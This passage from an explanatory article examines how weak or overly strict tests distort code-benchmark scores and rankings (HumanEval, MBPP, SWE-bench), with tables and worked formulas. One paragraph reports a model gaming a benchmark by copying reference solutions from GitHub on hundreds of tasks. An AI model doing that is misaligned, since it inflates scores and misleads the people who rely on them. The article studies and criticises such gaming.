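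| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy, given that earlier attempts failed | Share of passes at this attempt that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 2 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 58% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt is a net loss, even if computing is free. In the measured results, with the harm set at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models.

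### When rankings survive

If two models have the same a and the same b, subtracting one pass-rate equation from the other gives

p₁ − p₂ = (1 − a − b)(c₁ − c₂).

As long as the two error rates, a and b, add up to less than 1, the better model has the higher expected score, but its lead shrinks. With a = 0.19 and b = 0.10, a true lead of ten points appears as 7.1, so random variation can hide it more easily.

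Unequal errors can reverse the order:

| | Programs that are correct | Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs that fail | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 75% | 31% | 0% | 83% |
| Model Y | 78% | 5% | 0% | 79% |

Model X scores four points higher than Y, although Y's true pass rate is three points higher. False passes cause this reversal by adding nearly eight points to X's score and only one to Y's. In general, errors reverse a ranking when they raise the worse model's score relative to the better model's by more than the better model's true lead.

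Researchers who assume equal error rates have to check that assumption for each set of models. Iyengar's rates for HumanEval differ twentyfold between the weakest and strongest models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classed from none to almost three-quarters of a model's passes on samples of SWE-bench Pro as unearned, depending on the model.

Correcting each model's pass rate with its own error rates is better in principle, but the corrections add uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes an experiment outside coding in which an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 points between two conditions. Correcting each condition separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points, while a language model's direct ratings of every case gave 7.0 points.

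On SWE-bench Verified, Dong and colleagues found that the strengthened tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each top-30 agent's passing patches. After allowing for sampling noise, these rates differed by about two points, while neighbouring agents in the ranking were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Under the strengthened tests, eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied swapped places.

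Dong and colleagues also removed the same share of passes at random, and this reversed about eight pairs too, so the reversals under the stricter tests don't prove that weak tests had put the agents in the wrong order. The gaps between neighbours were too small to mean much under either set of tests. Comparisons between larger groups are more reliable. The leader and the agents statistically indistinguishable from it made up 23 of the 30 agents with the original tests, but only five with the stricter ones.

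### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

OpenAI reported a top score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%.

The top score corresponds to 587 of the 731 public tasks. The table shows the fewest broken tasks the model could have passed, assuming it solved every sound one.

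| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks passed | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest passes on tasks with other faults | 26 | 36 |

Weak tests make a task easier to pass, which explains part of the excess but can't explain all of it. Even if the model passed every sound task and every task with weak tests, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks that the reviewers considered broken for other reasons, such as an overly strict test.

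An overly strict test rejects some correct programs but may accept others, because a model may happen to choose the detail the test requires or infer it from the project's existing code. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Before the repairs, 18 of these tasks had not been passed by any agent configuration, but each of the other nine had been passed by at least one.

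A model can also find the required detail by looking up the answer. In one of Dan and colleagues' runs, a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When GitHub was blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 it no longer solved make up almost 16% of the benchmark, although some of that drop may be ordinary variation between runs. It is unknown whether copying contributed to the 80.3% score.

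The 30% is therefore not b. If b were 0.30 and a were zero, the formula would put the share of correct programs at 115%. For any value of a below 0.80, a score of 80.3% implies that b is less than 0.20, but c can still vary widely. With a = 0.30, for example, c is 0.72 if no correct program fails and 0.91 if 15% do.

### From "passes" to "can do the task"

Suppose a model passes MBPP's merge-sort task, and someone concludes that it can write a merge sort. The conclusion depends on five premises:

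1. **The recorded pass is real.** Grading software can misread the results, and an unstable test can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. *Large Language Monkeys* gives the example of two SWE-bench Lite tasks involving Python sets, where patches that didn't fix the order of the items passed only on some runs.
2. **The program sorts every list correctly.** The three assertions support this only as far as they would have caught a program that doesn't. A version that loses repeated numbers passes all three, so this premise needs more tests or a careful reading of the code.
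3. **The program is a merge sort.** The pass provides no evidence for this, because a bubble sort would have passed too. Someone has to inspect the code.
4. **The model would also succeed on similar tasks that it hasn't seen.** It may have memorised the solution, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of a benchmark for reproducing scientific results, describes how developers adjust prompts, tools and time limits in response to failures on a fixed set of tasks. The score rises, but part of the gain may not carry over to other work.
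5. **The model succeeds often enough for the intended use.** Many of the MBPP problems that Austin and colleagues' models solved had only one or two passing programs among 80. That shows that success is possible, but a user who asks once will usually get a program that fails.

More assertions would strengthen only the second premise. New tasks would help with the fourth, and repeated attempts with the fifth.

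A failed test is also inconclusive evidence of what a model can't do unless the test is fair, the prompt states what the test requires, and the model gets enough attempts to have a reasonable chance of success. If an overly strict test rejects a correct merge sort, the failure shows only that the model's code broke a rule the prompt didn't state.
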